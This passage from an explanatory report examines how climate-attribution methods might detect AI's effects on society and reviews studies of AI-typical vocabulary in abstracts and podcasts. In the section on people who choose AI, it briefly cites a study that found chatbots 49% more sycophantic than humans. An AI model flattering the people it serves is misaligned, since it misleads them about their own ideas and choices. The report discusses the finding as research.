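A sensitive indicator can also show whether a remedy is working. The oceans warm and cool slowly, so surface temperatures would respond late to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and natural variability would make the response harder to see. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* therefore looks for the first signs of success in the stratosphere. Ozone recovery already provides an example. In Guan and colleagues' simulations, the recovery between 2000 and 2014 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 in the upper stratosphere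 but is not significant in the global average for the lower stratosphere.

Detecting a change early with such indicators does not show that the harm is large. A signal-to-noise ratio measures how easy a change is to detect, and it can be high simply because the noise is low. The ratio of 49.3 for the upper stratosphere does not mean that its cooling is ten times as serious as the warming of the troposphere. In 1885 the stratospheric signal would have shown that people were changing the atmosphere, when the warming below was still too small to detect. Scientists would still have needed a theory to work out how much warming might follow and what damage it could do.

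It is hard to know whether earlier detection would have changed what people did. Santer and his co-authors think it could conceivably have led to earlier cuts in emissions, while Guan and colleagues say nobody can know how it would have affected the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The history of CFCs suggests that an explanation of the danger can matter more than an early measurement. Molina and Rowland's prediction of ozone loss had led many people and some governments to stop using CFCs in spray cans by 1980, but scientists did not report the predicted loss in the upper stratosphere until later in the 1980s.

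## From climate to society: the data and assumptions the methods need

Using the fingerprint regression on AI would require the same five inputs as in climate science: a long baseline, a record of the forcing, a predicted fingerprint, an estimate of internal variability and a list of rival causes. Existing surveys and archives could supply part of the first two. The other three are harder to obtain because climate scientists get them largely from physics and climate models, and nobody has a model of society good enough to run with and without AI.

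### A baseline and a record of AI use

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. AI has no equivalent record, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which calls for a continuous record of how AI systems affect people's health, learning, work and welfare. The proposed record is modeled partly on the Framingham Heart Study, which followed the residents of one town for decades and gave medicine the idea of a "risk factor".

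For many outcomes, though, a baseline already exists. Pollsters, statistical agencies and publishers were recording opinions, jobs and writing long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That date is a reasonable end for the baseline if the suspected cause is AI that generates text. It is too late for AI in general, since algorithms were already ranking search results and scoring credit applications. If nobody tested a skill before 2022, such as drafting an argument unaided, researchers can no longer collect a baseline for it. Participants at a Carnegie Endowment (2025) workshop on generative AI and the information people receive considered the choice of baseline one of four questions that anyone doing serious measurement would have to answer.

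Before industrialisation, the climate fluctuated around a fairly steady average, but society would keep changing even without AI. Its baseline therefore has to include these changes, such as the long decline in support for the death penalty. This makes the baseline partly a forecast, and it becomes less reliable the further it runs past 2022.

The record of AI use, the forcing in this case, is short but improving. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. A national total is of limited use for attribution, because many other things have also risen since 2022. Differences between groups are more informative. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a survey of 1,163 American adults and found that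 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. But education also affects people's jobs, health and opinions, which makes the effect of AI use harder to isolate.

Counting users does not measure the dose either, because an hour with a chatbot might be spent on homework, a medical worry or a quarrel with a friend. Parikh and colleagues propose recording which tools people can reach, which they use, how much, for what purpose and how far they depend on them. AI companies know much of this, but their logs cover only their own users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes.

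Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for whole societies, including AI's share of economic output (counted separately from labour and capital) and the proportion of widely read or watched content that comes mainly from AI. These would cover people who never use a chatbot. But *Reality Check* (2025) describes research on AI's longer-term effects as fragmented, with no single system for measuring them.

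### A predicted pattern

Climate scientists can run a model with only one cause at work. For AI, the nearest substitute is an experiment on individuals. In the writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI made people's paragraphs seem more extreme and more confident, but also clearer and more informative. That combination is a candidate fingerprint of AI. Growing political hostility might also make public writing more extreme and confident, but there is no obvious reason it would make the writing clearer.

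Experiments are less helpful for predicting the size of an effect in a whole society. Parikh and colleagues liken short experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. In the network model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people's stubbornness determined whether the effect of an AI edit grew or shrank. A scaling factor could correct the predicted size if the predicted pattern was right.

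The pattern could also be wrong, because more use may not mean more of the same effect. Parikh and colleagues think that moderate use might help people's health while extreme use harms it. Suppose that, compared with no use, one hour a day raises a wellbeing score by 2 points and two hours lower it by 2. With equal numbers of people in all three groups, a straight line fitted to these results falls by one point an hour. An analyst using that line would wrongly conclude that the first hour was harmful.

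### Internal variability without a control run

The obvious replacement for a control run is data from before 2022. The first of the two conditions in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* is independence from the observations. Older data partly meet this condition because they cannot contain chance fluctuations that began after 2022, but a slow swing in opinion may span both periods.

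Estimating the noise is harder. Monthly surveys from 1990 to 2021 contain only eight separate four-year periods, far fewer than the separate trends in a long control run. The latest four-year trend must therefore lie about 2.5 standard deviations from the average of those eight to be significant at the 5% level, instead of about two with many periods. Eight periods are also too few to estimate an invertible noise matrix for more than seven indicators. Splitting the data among the 50 American states would help less than it seems, because a national recession affects all of them.

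A longer record is not necessarily better. The death penalty polls go back to 1936 and contain 21 four-year periods, but those periods include a world war and the arrival of television. Treating such upheavals as ordinary noise may hide a real effect of AI, but removing every unusual year will make the noise look smaller than it is and effects too easy to find.

Without a simulator, analysts also can't test the method on cases where they know the answer. They could partly make up for this by pretending that AI arrived in an earlier year, such as 2006 or 2014, and checking how often the method finds an "effect". A high rate of false alarms would be a good reason to distrust a positive result for 2022, but a low rate would be less informative because there are so few dates to try.

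### Rival causes since 2020

Physics limits the number of things that could have warmed the Earth. Theories of society are much less restrictive, and AI spread at a time when a good deal else was changing:

- The COVID-19 pandemic closed schools and workplaces, which affected learning, health and trust in institutions.
- Remote work changed how employers recruit, train and supervise people.
- Inflation rose sharply, and central banks raised interest rates.
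- Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.
- Short videos and new rules on ranking and moderation changed what people saw on social media.
- Wars and bitterly fought elections shifted political opinion.
- Pollsters continued to move surveys from telephone to the internet.

The best way to separate these causes from AI is to find people or outcomes that they affect differently. For example, a child who started school in 2023 missed the closures but has had AI around during school, while someone who left in 2021 went through the closures but finished before AI could affect their schooling. Causes also overlap within individual lives. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that long-term outcomes are difficult to trace to particular behaviours of an AI model, because many other personal and social influences also affect its users.

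### Why fingerprinting might work outside the climate

Climate scientists originally justified the regression by the fact that it worked. Lucarini and Chekroun (2024), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, derived it from response theory, a branch of physics that predicts how a fluctuating system reacts to a small push. They start with a system that has steady long-term statistics, add several weak outside influences, and show that the change in any measured quantity is approximately

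Y(t) = Σₚ εₚ ∫ Gₚ(t − s) gₚ(s) ds + R(t)

Here gₚ(s) is the history of cause p, and εₚ is its strength. The Green's function Gₚ gives the effect that remains a time t − s after a brief push. The integral adds up the remaining effects of all past pushes, the sum adds these effects across causes, and R(t) is the variability that would exist without these causes.

Suppose one unit of a cause raises an outcome by 0.3 in the same year, 0.2 the next year and 0.1 the year after. If the cause has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, the response in the third year is 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.4. Repeating the calculation for each place or group gives the fingerprint. The equation then has the same form as Allen and Tett's regression, except that every scaling factor is 1, as it would be if the model were perfect.

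Lucarini and Chekroun tested this on a simple climate model with 37 latitudes and two causes, a century-long rise in carbon dioxide and a burst of aerosols that peaked after about 50 years. In 100 simulated histories, the method could attribute changes to both causes between years 30 and 50. Later, the effect of the aerosols could no longer be distinguished from noise, while the attribution to carbon dioxide became clearer.

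The derivation uses nothing specific to air or water, and Lucarini and Chekroun write that it extends the method to "virtually any complex system", naming quantitative social science and finance as examples. However, they demonstrated the method only on climate models, and the mathematics requires several conditions that a society may not meet, such as a steady starting point, which an economy lacks.

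Another is that the influence must be weak enough that doubling the push doubles the response. In the network model of edited posts, this fails when the AI's pull is strong. With the less stubborn population (λ = 0.2), increasing the pull from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the final shift in opinion, from 0.008 to 0.015. Increasing it from 10% to 20% raises the shift only from 0.057 to 0.089, because opinion is already approaching the AI's neutral point. AI's influence on most political opinions may still be weak enough to meet this condition, but its influence on a job it can do entirely by itself probably is not.

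Causes can also interact. An employer whose staff went remote during the pandemic may find it easier to hand their work to AI, so the two changes together could have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Lucarini and Chekroun, much like Allen and Tett, allow for this by adding extra fingerprints. Three causes would need up to nine extra fingerprints, which analysts would normally calculate from additional model runs. With a few years of social data and no model, analysts have little hope of estimating so many.

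The list of rivals above suggests that the danger of omitting an important cause is much greater for AI than for the climate.

The remaining condition is that the system must not be close to a tipping point, where it recovers so slowly from disturbances that small pushes accumulate. A steady push of one point a year eventually moves an opinion by two points if half of any disturbance remains after a year, but by 20 points if 95% remains. Job applications might have a tipping point, since each employer has less reason to ask for covering letters once other employers have stopped trusting them. Slower recovery gives some warning because it makes each measurement more like the one before, but detecting this usually takes a long record.

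### How researchers attribute the impacts of warming

The closest precedent is research on how warming affects farming, health and wildlife. These researchers also deal with many causes and with systems that would change even without warming. They often have no single model that covers everything from emissions to the final impact, so they may work in steps. One study links a glacier's retreat to warmer local summers, and another links warming across Europe to human emissions.

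A similar chain for AI might start with experiments on how it changes a text, then estimate how much of what people read contains such changes, and end with the effect on their opinions. Each step would be easier to study than the whole, but the results of one step have to apply to the next. Warming across a continent over a year differs from summer warming around one glacier, just as reading one paragraph in an experiment differs from scrolling through hundreds of posts.

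The studies also treat showing that a warmer climate harmed a crop and showing that people caused the warming as separate steps. Similarly, a study that traced poorer concentration to screen time would not have traced it to AI.

Some of the most confident findings about the impacts of climate change are that species have moved towards the poles or changed the timing of events such as flowering. These findings are based on combined studies of many species. Evidence for an effect of AI could become convincing in the same way if the effect appeared in many countries and professions in proportion to their use of AI. That agreement would be weaker evidence if all the studies shared the same bias, such as assuming that heavier users of AI are otherwise similar to everyone else.

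### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Analysts without a simulator can try to attribute changes from observations alone. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024) compares one such method, Granger causality, with the use of climate models. Under the definition that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, X causes Y if past values of X improve a prediction of Y based on the past of Y and other relevant variables. The analyst fits one regression with X and one without it, then tests whether X significantly improves the prediction.

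Two series that both rise over time usually appear related. Risser and colleagues note that ice cream sales or the number of pet dogs could seem to explain global warming. Analysts therefore often work with year-to-year changes. When Risser and colleagues did this for global temperature from 1900 to 2015, allowing for volcanoes and El Niño, the test statistic for human influence was 2.08, slightly below the roughly 2.3 required at the 5% level. Taking differences had removed most of the slow warming, where human influence is easiest to see. Since the test fell short of the threshold even with more than a century of temperature data, four years of AI data are unlikely to be enough.

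Analysts can also estimate a statistical counterfactual from observations by fitting a regression and then entering a value that never occurred, such as no AI use. If support for a policy falls by 0.04 points for each one-point rise in weekly AI use, then setting use to zero instead of 65% raises estimated support by 2.6 points. But if the regression leaves out a rival cause that rose along with AI use, the 0.04 will include part of that cause's effect.

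The alternative, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, defines a cause by what would happen if someone intervened to change it. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, apply this to long-term trends. If an outcome has probability p₁ with the cause and p₀ without it, then under certain assumptions:

- The probability that the cause was necessary is 1 − p₀/p₁.
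- The probability that it was sufficient is 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).
- The probability that it was both is p₁ − p₀.

The probability that a cause was necessary has the same formula as the fraction of attributable risk in event attribution. Suppose a town's newspaper has a 20% chance of closing within five years without AI and a 60% chance with it. If the paper closes, the probability that AI was necessary is 0.67. The probability that AI would be sufficient to close a paper that would otherwise survive is 0.5, and the probability that it is both necessary and sufficient is 0.4. A court assigning responsibility would care most about necessity, while a government deciding whether to act would care more about sufficiency.

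These formulas assume that nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, and that the cause never prevents the outcome. AI could easily violate the second assumption. For example, it could draw readers away from one newspaper but cut another's costs enough to save it. Hannart and Naveau also point out that the counterfactual requires a simulation with every cause except the one being studied, whereas the usual fingerprint comes from a simulation with that cause alone. A trial that withdraws AI from randomly chosen schools would come close to the right comparison, because everything else in those schools would continue as usual, but it could not show what would happen if AI disappeared from the whole society.

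### Fingerprints that withstand other changes

A fingerprint may work well until some other cause changes more than it did in the past. Székely, Sippel and colleagues addressed this problem in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022), using a technique called anchor regression. They trained a statistical model to estimate carbon dioxide's warming influence from simulated temperature maps. In the training data, the sun's output varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in either direction, but in the hardest test it varied by 25.

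An ordinary regression had a typical error of 0.33 watts per square metre when the sun was normal and 1.32 when it was not, because it attributed part of the sun's effect to carbon dioxide. Anchor regression adds a penalty for errors that correlate with a rival cause, here the sun. With a strong penalty, the error rose to 0.42 under a normal sun but fell to 0.62 under an abnormal one.

An analyst studying AI could use the unemployment rate in the same way, to make it less likely that a severe recession would look like an effect of AI. The analyst would still have to know which rival causes to include and have data in which those causes varied. Székely and colleagues also trained their model on simulations in which they knew the true amount of carbon dioxide. For AI, the training data would have to come from real places, with imperfect measures of AI use and only a few years of history.

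### People who choose, influence one another and react

Everyone is exposed to rising carbon dioxide, but people choose whether to use chatbots, so users may differ from non-users for reasons other than the chatbots' effects. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to use the assistant, or both. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and that 60% of the lonely people and 30% of the others use chatbots. Then 33% of users are lonely, compared with 12.5% of non-users, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

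It also matters what people would have done instead. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin discusses a study that found chatbots 49% more sycophantic than humans. Those humans were mostly anonymous strangers online, but a chatbot might be replacing a friend, who could be just as flattering. Perhaps nobody yet knows what chatbots are replacing for most users.

People who never use AI may still be affected by it, for example when an AI system handles their insurance claim or sets their waiting time in an emergency department. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which depends on what someone does, and ambient exposure, which comes from shared surroundings. Suppose AI shifts an opinion by four points among the 65% of adults who use it each week and by three points among everyone else. The average shift is 3.65 points,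 but the difference between users and non-users is only one point. Comparing whole towns or countries would capture more of the effect, although an update to a popular model can reach millions of people wherever they live.

Such updates also change the exposure. Most surveys would count daily chatbot use in 2023 and in 2026 as the same thing, so a single scaling factor would average over quite different systems. But these changes can help researchers too. When a company changes its safety filters on a known date, they can compare outcomes before and after, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

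People may also change their behaviour or their answers because they know about the research. Launching a weather balloon does not change how the atmosphere behaves, but a student who keeps a diary of AI use may start to use AI less. Public debate can affect survey answers too. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 42% of users said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had worsened it, yet 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically. These answers may partly reflect what people have heard about AI, so they are a poor substitute for testing how well people think.

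If people act on a warning, they may prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. Health authorities that expect more deaths in heatwaves can open cooling centres, and deaths may then stay level even though the heat has become more dangerous. A school that moves its exams back to pen and paper could prevent a decline in writing skills before anyone detects it. Researchers would need a record of such measures to tell whether the response worked or the technology was harmless.

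### Proposals so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply climate fingerprinting to AI's effects on society. Lucarini and Chekroun mention social science only in general terms. The nearest detailed proposal, by Parikh and colleagues, uses methods from environmental epidemiology and focuses on health.

Their worked example is a study of whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression among people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis. The study would follow them for 12 months, measure their use through questionnaires and phone logs, and adjust for their earlier mental health, family circumstances, friendships and use of social media. The outcome would be a diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire.

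Such a study would provide a careful measure of exposure and an estimate of the response to it, both of which fingerprinting lacks. It would not show whether depression among teenagers as a whole had risen by more than its usual fluctuations, or how much of any rise was due to AI. For that, researchers would have to combine its results with long-running national surveys and evidence on the rival causes. They would also have to find a way to estimate ambient exposure, since even teenagers who never used a chatbot would have friends who did.

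## 2022 to 2026: AI's traces in writing and speech

Published writing offers the closest match to a climate fingerprint among the things AI may be changing. Archives hold millions of scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, so the baseline is long and chance variation is small. The start date is clear, because hardly anyone could write with a capable chatbot before November 2022. The pattern of word use is also distinctive. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT, revise abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The revision multiplied the odds that an abstract contained the word "delve" by about 380.

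### Counting excess words

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated excess deaths by subtracting the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same for words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts, published between 2010 and 2024, from the biomedical database PubMed. For each word they then followed three steps:

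1. Find the share of abstracts in each year that contain the word at least once.
2. Project the share for 2024 from those for 2021 and 2022. If the share rose between those years, assume that it went on rising at the same rate. If it fell, keep it at the 2022 level.
3. Subtract the projected share from the actual one.

They left 2023 out of the projection because AI might already have affected it. In symbols, the projected share is

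q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

A word that appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 would have a projected share of 13% for 2024. If 18% of abstracts contained it that year, the excess would be five percentage points.

The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its earlier trend. If people's own vocabulary had kept to that trend, the extra abstracts must have got the word from AI, which means AI processed at least 5.2% of abstracts, or about 78,000 of the 1.5 million papers that PubMed adds each year. The true number could be much higher, because AI does not put "potential" into every abstract it edits, and some of those abstracts would have contained the word anyway.

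A group of words gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than a single word, because an abstract counts if it contains any word in the group. Kobak and colleagues got 13.6% from a group of 291 rare words and 13.4% from a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "across". They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

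To check whether this change was unusual, they repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word had an excess of more than one point. During the pandemic, as many as 190 words a year crossed the threshold for a clear excess, and in 2024, 454 did. Almost all the pandemic words related to subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas almost all the 2024 words were stylistic, and most were verbs. "Delves", for example, appeared 28 times as often as projected. A new research topic would bring new nouns, and it is hard to think of another event around 2022 that would have led biomedical researchers in many fields to use words like "showcasing" more often.

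### Mixture estimates

A minimum of 13.5% leaves open how much AI-assisted writing there really was. Let h be the share of human-written texts that contain a word, a the share of AI-processed texts that contain it, and f the share in the whole collection. If AI processed a fraction β of the texts, then

f = (1 − β)·h + β·a

and therefore

β = (f − h) / (a − h)

This is the fingerprint regression with a single cause. The differences a − h across many words form the predicted pattern, and β is the scaling factor.

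Researchers can estimate h from texts written before ChatGPT, and a from sample texts that AI models have written or revised. They then find the mixture of human and AI word frequencies that best fits the collection. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate the AI-assisted share of text by late 2024 at 18% for complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 24% for press releases on one corporate newswire and 14% for United Nations press releases. The method also attributed about 1.5% of the complaints written before ChatGPT to AI, which is a rough measure of its false positive rate.

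A mixture estimate depends on assumptions about which models people used and what they asked for, which nobody knows. Suppose that a word appears in 10% of human texts and 20% of the collection. If it appears in 60% of the sample AI texts, β, the estimated share of AI texts in the collection, is 10/50, or 20%. If a different prompt produces the word only 35% of the time, β is 10/25, or 40%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two groups studying computer science abstracts from early 2024 did get different estimates, 18% and 35%.

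The same weakness makes it hard to interpret the levelling-off from late 2023 that Liang and colleagues found in all four kinds of text. AI adoption may have slowed, or newer models may have written less like the samples.

### Nine papers in ten

Holzwarth and colleagues avoided sample texts by using the fact that a can't be more than 1, since no word can appear in more than 100% of texts. Replacing a with 1 gives a minimum for β that is higher than the simple excess:

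β ≥ (f − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these". The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%, so the simple excess is 17 points. But about a third of the abstracts that AI processed would have contained "these" anyway, and that third is not included in the simple excess. Dividing the 17 points by 67%, the share of abstracts that would have lacked the word without AI, raises the minimum share of AI-processed abstracts to 25%.

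They then searched for the group of marker words that gave the highest minimum without too large a margin of error. Such a group is usually so broad that nearly every AI-processed text contains at least one of its words. The real value of a is then close to 1, so they treat the minimum as an estimate. In a collection of 1.2 million papers published since 2017, the minimum for December 2025 was 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

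The 89% is the share of papers with signs of AI in at least one place, not the share of text written by AI. The researchers also compared random 255-word passages and found signs of AI in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections.

These estimates are sensitive to small errors in h, the share of papers expected to contain at least one word from a fixed list without AI. In 2025, 95% of papers contained a listed word, compared with 83% in 2022, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use at 68%. Their estimate implies an h of about 84%, so that AI accounted for 11 of the 16 points between h and 100%. If changes in people's own habits had raised h to 88%, the same data would have given an estimate of 58%. The researchers tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two points, but they had supplied it with accurate human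 word frequencies, so the test could not reveal an error in h.

Surveys offer some independent support. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write, and note that people may under-report their use.

### What a shift in words can measure

The researchers Topaz and Bahl, cited in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026), argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common AI use is and should not support conclusions about what determines that use. Just as a thermometer is calibrated against known temperatures, this measure would have to be calibrated against a large collection of papers whose authors had reliably recorded how they used AI.

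The objection is strongest for comparisons between groups. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the United Kingdom. But 91% of British papers already contained a marker word in 2022, compared with 72% of Korean ones, so the British estimate rests on a much smaller share of papers without one and has a wider margin of error. Kobak and colleagues had earlier suggested that native speakers might use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting its odd words. If so, differences between countries in estimated AI use could partly reflect how carefully people edit.

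Some evidence suggests that the markers do measure AI use, though imprecisely. *Lexical Diffusion* compared articles in one ophthalmology journal whose authors disclosed help from AI with articles whose authors did not. The articles with disclosures had more marker words in their discussion sections, but ordinary academic words showed no difference. This is only a partial calibration, since authors who disclosed nothing may also have used AI.

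The markers also increasingly occur together. In 2022, papers that used "pivotal" were hardly more likely than others to use "underscore" (a correlation of 0.03), but by 2024 the correlation was 0.45, according to Kousha and Thelwall's abstract in infoDOCKET's *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT* (2025). This overlap would be less likely if each word had come into fashion separately.

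### A test in Korean

Lee applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 Korean abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026, and checked for false alarms by also running it on years up to 2022. These placebo years produced an excess of at most 2.2 points for a single word and 2.9 for a group. Lee also chose the group of words from one half of the journals and measured their excess in the other half, for the same reason that climate scientists test their weights on a second stretch of control run.

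The real excess was much larger. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 5.3%, while the plainer *araboda* ("look into") appeared about a quarter as often as its trend predicted. Estimates of AI use based on these changes depend heavily on the method.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 (January to August) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from a single word | 10.5% | 16.1% |
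| Minimum from a group of words | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Estimate with the procedure of Holzwarth and colleagues | 41.9% | 72.1% |

*Share of Korean abstracts that AI had processed, as calculated by Lee.*

These figures are compatible, since the first two are minimums and the third is an estimate. But they support Topaz and Bahl's point, because the same abstracts can yield 16% or 72%. Lee calls the minimums conditional because they hold only if the old trends would have continued and the excess did not come from authors who picked up the new style by reading it.

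The timing is stronger evidence about the cause. The Korean abstracts showed nothing unusual in 2023 and began to change in late 2024. Most of the articles also had English abstracts, which had changed a year earlier. A new research topic or a different mix of journals should have affected both languages at about the same time, whereas authors may well have used AI for their English first.

Lee also had AI models write or revise 1,437 Korean abstracts, and they reproduced most of the rising words. One exception was the word for "structural", which rose from about 2% of real abstracts to 15%, although no model used it in more than 6%. A different prompt might produce it more often, or Korean researchers might have adopted it for their own reasons. Subject matter may also account for part of the overall excess. The excess for 2026 fell from 33.0 points to 14.7 when Lee kept only the words that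 all three AI annotators classed as style.

### Changes in the trend after November 2022

Individual words are easy to count, but they are a small part of how people write. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, measured sentence structure, punctuation and readability as well, in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints on AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before a known event and allows the level and slope to change after it:

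yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

- yₜ is the average of some feature, such as word length, in month t.
- β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the slope before the event.
- Iₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so β₂ is any sudden jump.
- Tₜ is 0 before the event and then counts the months since, so β₃ is the change in slope.
- εₜ is whatever the trends do not explain.

Suppose a readability score stood at 10 when ChatGPT came out and had been rising by 0.1 a year. If it then jumped by 0.2 and rose by 0.4 a year, it would reach 11.4 after three years. The old trend would have taken it to 10.3. Of the 1.1 difference, 0.2 comes from the jump and 0.9 from three years of rising 0.3 a year faster.

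Hubarava and Ineichen found such changes in all four fields. One of their measures was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the length of words and sentences. The slope of the grade level increased by 0.54 grades a year in AI research, but by only 0.17 in medicine. If the increase in AI research lasted from November 2022 to April 2026, abstracts in that field ended up about 1.8 grades above the old trend. Longer words accounted for most of the change in AI research. At the same time, phrases were nested less deeply within sentences, which made the prose simpler by that measure.

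The regression cannot identify what caused a change. Anything else that began around November 2022 would also affect β₂ and β₃, and AI research was growing fast, with many new authors and topics. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore also fitted the regression within separate topics, and they avoided attributing individual changes to AI. The evidence for AI as the cause comes largely from the other studies, which compare the direction of change with text produced by language models.

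The method also needs data from before the event. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* counted words typical of AI on 490,000 web pages and found that they rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. But the sample contains only pages published after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much the use of these words fluctuated before then, or whether they were already becoming more common.

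### Podcasts and academic talks

When the word "delve" appears in a published text, a chatbot may have added it while editing. But if people start to say it in conversation, their own vocabulary may have changed. Yakura and colleagues looked for this change in recordings of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 824,634 podcast episodes.

Yakura and colleagues compared each word with a synthetic control, an artificial comparison built from cases that the suspected cause should not have affected. Economists have used this method to study California's tobacco control programme by comparing the state with a weighted mixture of other states. For "delve", Yakura and colleagues used a weighted mixture of other words. They started with words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, and removed those closest in meaning to "delve" because a rise in "delve" might reduce the use of its synonyms. From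 the rest, they picked the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT. They then found the weighted average that best matched "delve", using weights that were not negative and added up to 1.

In a simplified case, "delve" might have matched a mixture of 60% word A and 40% word B. If A later appears in 1.0% of episodes and B in 1.5%, the synthetic control predicts 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2% for "delve". An actual share of 1.7% would be 42% higher than predicted.

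A gap like this could still arise by chance, because no mixture predicts a word perfectly. The researchers therefore ran a placebo test. They treated each of the 100 comparison words in turn as though ChatGPT had affected it, built a synthetic control for it, and measured how much worse the match became after November 2022. If r of the n placebo words deteriorate at least as much as "delve", the p-value is

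p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

In the academic talks, none of the 100 placebos did, so p is 1/101, or 0.010. This is the lowest value 100 placebos can produce, so the test cannot support a stronger claim. A short control run in climate science has the same limitation.

The main problem with the talks is that many speakers read from a script or notes. A professor who read aloud a lecture polished by ChatGPT would produce the same result without having changed how they normally speak. The podcasts were a better test because Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes with at least two speakers who took turns, and trained a classifier to recognise unscripted speech from hesitations and other features of the sound. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, again with p = 0.010. It was 32% more common in education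 podcasts and 31% more common in business podcasts, but slightly less common in sports podcasts.

"Delve" was already notorious, so a result for that word alone could reflect a lucky choice of word. The researchers also studied 3,535 words, fitting a model to each in which the slope of the gap between the word and its synthetic control could change at one date, called the change point. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 sped up relative to their controls after its release and 8 slowed down. On average, the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster relative to their controls than before. The effect weakened as the researchers included words that ChatGPT favoured less. When they moved the change point to earlier dates, so that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT came out, the average change was close to zero. A general drift in the language would be unlikely to produce this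 combination of results.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) supports the finding with another collection of unscripted speech. The use of words typical of AI rose moderately after 2022, while the use of comparable synonyms did not. The study did not determine the cause.

The podcast sample probably still includes some scripted episodes, because the classifier was right about 90% of the time, and a host can use questions drafted by AI in an otherwise spontaneous conversation. If such preparation became more common after 2022, it would account for part of the increase. ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words, because it could influence the whole language to some extent. The podcasters are English speakers who chose to broadcast, many of them on subjects close to AI.

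Yakura and colleagues avoided the problem of scripts by running an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Because the researchers assigned the synonyms at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people also adopt words from one another in conversation, and the experiment followed the participants for only minutes.

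### Markers that fade once people know them

In podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later dropped below the level of the synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in a general sample. The pattern in writing was similar. Lee cites work by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta, who found that "delve" became less common in abstracts after people had widely discussed it as a sign of AI, while less well-known markers continued to rise.

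People may have started to avoid "delve" because it was known as a sign of AI writing, or newer models may have stopped overusing it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI made free to use in May 2024, still multiplied the odds of the word by about 40 when it revised abstracts. GPT-5, released in 2025, used it less than human authors did. The word's use in podcasts began to fall while the model current at the time still overused it, so avoidance probably played a part. Avoidance would also help explain why use fell below its earlier level instead of just returning to it.

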